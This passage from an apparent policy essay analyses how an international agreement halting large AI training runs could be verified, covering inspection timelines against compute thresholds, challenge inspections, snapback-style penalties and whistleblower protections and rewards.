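At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, the warehouse's 10,000 accelerators would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3 days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁶ in about 10 months. Inspectors would have to notice the site, get in and reach a finding within that time, and leave the other states time to respond. If the technician called on day 20 of a 29-day run, nine days would remain.

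The same formula shows how large a hidden site would have to be to finish a run before each procedure did:

| Procedure | Days | Accelerators to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁵ | To reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI treaty: explanation, then entry | 6 | 4,800 | 48,000 | 480,000 |
| North Korea, 1993: request for a search to referral | 51 | 570 | 5,700 | 57,000 |
| Iran, 2002–2006: disclosure to referral | 1,270 | 23 | 230 | 2,300 |

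The six days don't include the search itself or the council's decision, for which the draft sets no deadline. They also assume that the run starts on the day of the request. Even so, a six-day procedure would be fast enough for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because 480,000 accelerators would be extremely hard for a country to hide.

The procedure would be too slow for the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the warehouse would pass on the third day. A state could skip the request for an explanation and ask for a search at once, but the council would still have to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its five-day deadline may need to be shorter. No plausible escalation procedure could reliably finish before a three-day training run does, so a halt with such a low limit has to prevent thousands of chips from going missing.

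A late finding would still have some value. The US government could stop the company from using the new model, although nobody could be sure of finding every copy. Other states would know they could no longer rely on the halt.

### Saving time before a dispute starts

Inspectors can search fastest when they need no new permission. If they already work inside a company, as AI Frontiers proposes, they can ask about an odd log entry within the hour. Standing access to known companies would not cover an undeclared warehouse, so the agreement also needs a fast way to get inspectors into such sites.

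The draft treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but the United States could veto any search on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a search goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. If the treaty adopted that rule, a search requested by China would go ahead unless China voted against it, because the council's only members would be China and the United States. The yearly limit would prevent harassment through repeated inspections.

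Each country could also agree to use some of its searches every year, whether or not it suspected anything. The United States and Russia treated their yearly missile inspections this way, so requesting one wasn't an accusation. China could then search the warehouse as a routine visit without explaining how it had learned of it. While inspectors waited for entry, foreign officials could watch the site and check vehicles leaving it, as the draft already allows.

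### Making consequences automatic

Negotiators can also stop a veto from protecting a state that refuses entry. The 2015 Iran deal did this with a rule called snapback. Any main party could complain that Iran was in serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Vetoing that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

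Snapback bypassed the veto, but it didn't get inspectors back into Iran, and Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An automatic penalty can still be too slow, or too weak to change the state's decision.

For AI, the consequence should directly limit computing. The agreement could extend the draft's rule on switching off unverifiable chips to cover a refused search. If the US government kept inspectors out of the warehouse for more than 24 hours, the US company would have to switch off its declared accelerators until the inspectors got in. Inspectors at the declared sites could confirm the shutdown the same day. This would not stop the hidden chips, but the company's losses would grow with each day of refusal.

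False alarms would cost money too. At $2 per accelerator-hour, switching off 100,000 accelerators for six days would waste about $29 million of computing, and customers would lose their service. A state that repeatedly asked for searches on flimsy evidence might have to pay compensation. Automatically letting the other side resume training would be more dangerous, because a rival looking for an excuse to leave the halt could use a single refused visit as one.

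### Protecting people who report a breach

The technician may know about the warehouse weeks before any satellite image looks suspicious. National law can protect an employee who reports a company to the government, but it offers much less protection to someone who reports the government to foreigners. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site, described its weapons work to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, abducted him and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison.

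The draft AI treaty would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and to arrange safe travel. It would cancel any contract that barred an employee from reporting a breach, and would make mistreating a whistleblower a breach of the treaty. These promises would help people who could get out of the country, but someone in custody would depend on other states noticing and objecting.

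Money can make people more willing to risk reporting a violation. Wasil and colleagues point to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. At the same rates, a $290 million penalty for a 29-day forbidden run would earn the whistleblower $29 million to $87 million.

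Rewards from a rival government are more awkward. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran complained to the IAEA, stressing that the agency must keep its information confidential. A state that thinks inspectors are helping a rival recruit informants has another reason to keep the inspectors out. A reward from an international fund that all members pay into would be less provocative than a Chinese payment to an American technician.

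The technician also needs a safe way to make contact, since a determined government could block calls and messages. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors spoke privately to everyone at a site, or to a random selection, a meeting with the technician would not show who had told them about the warehouse.
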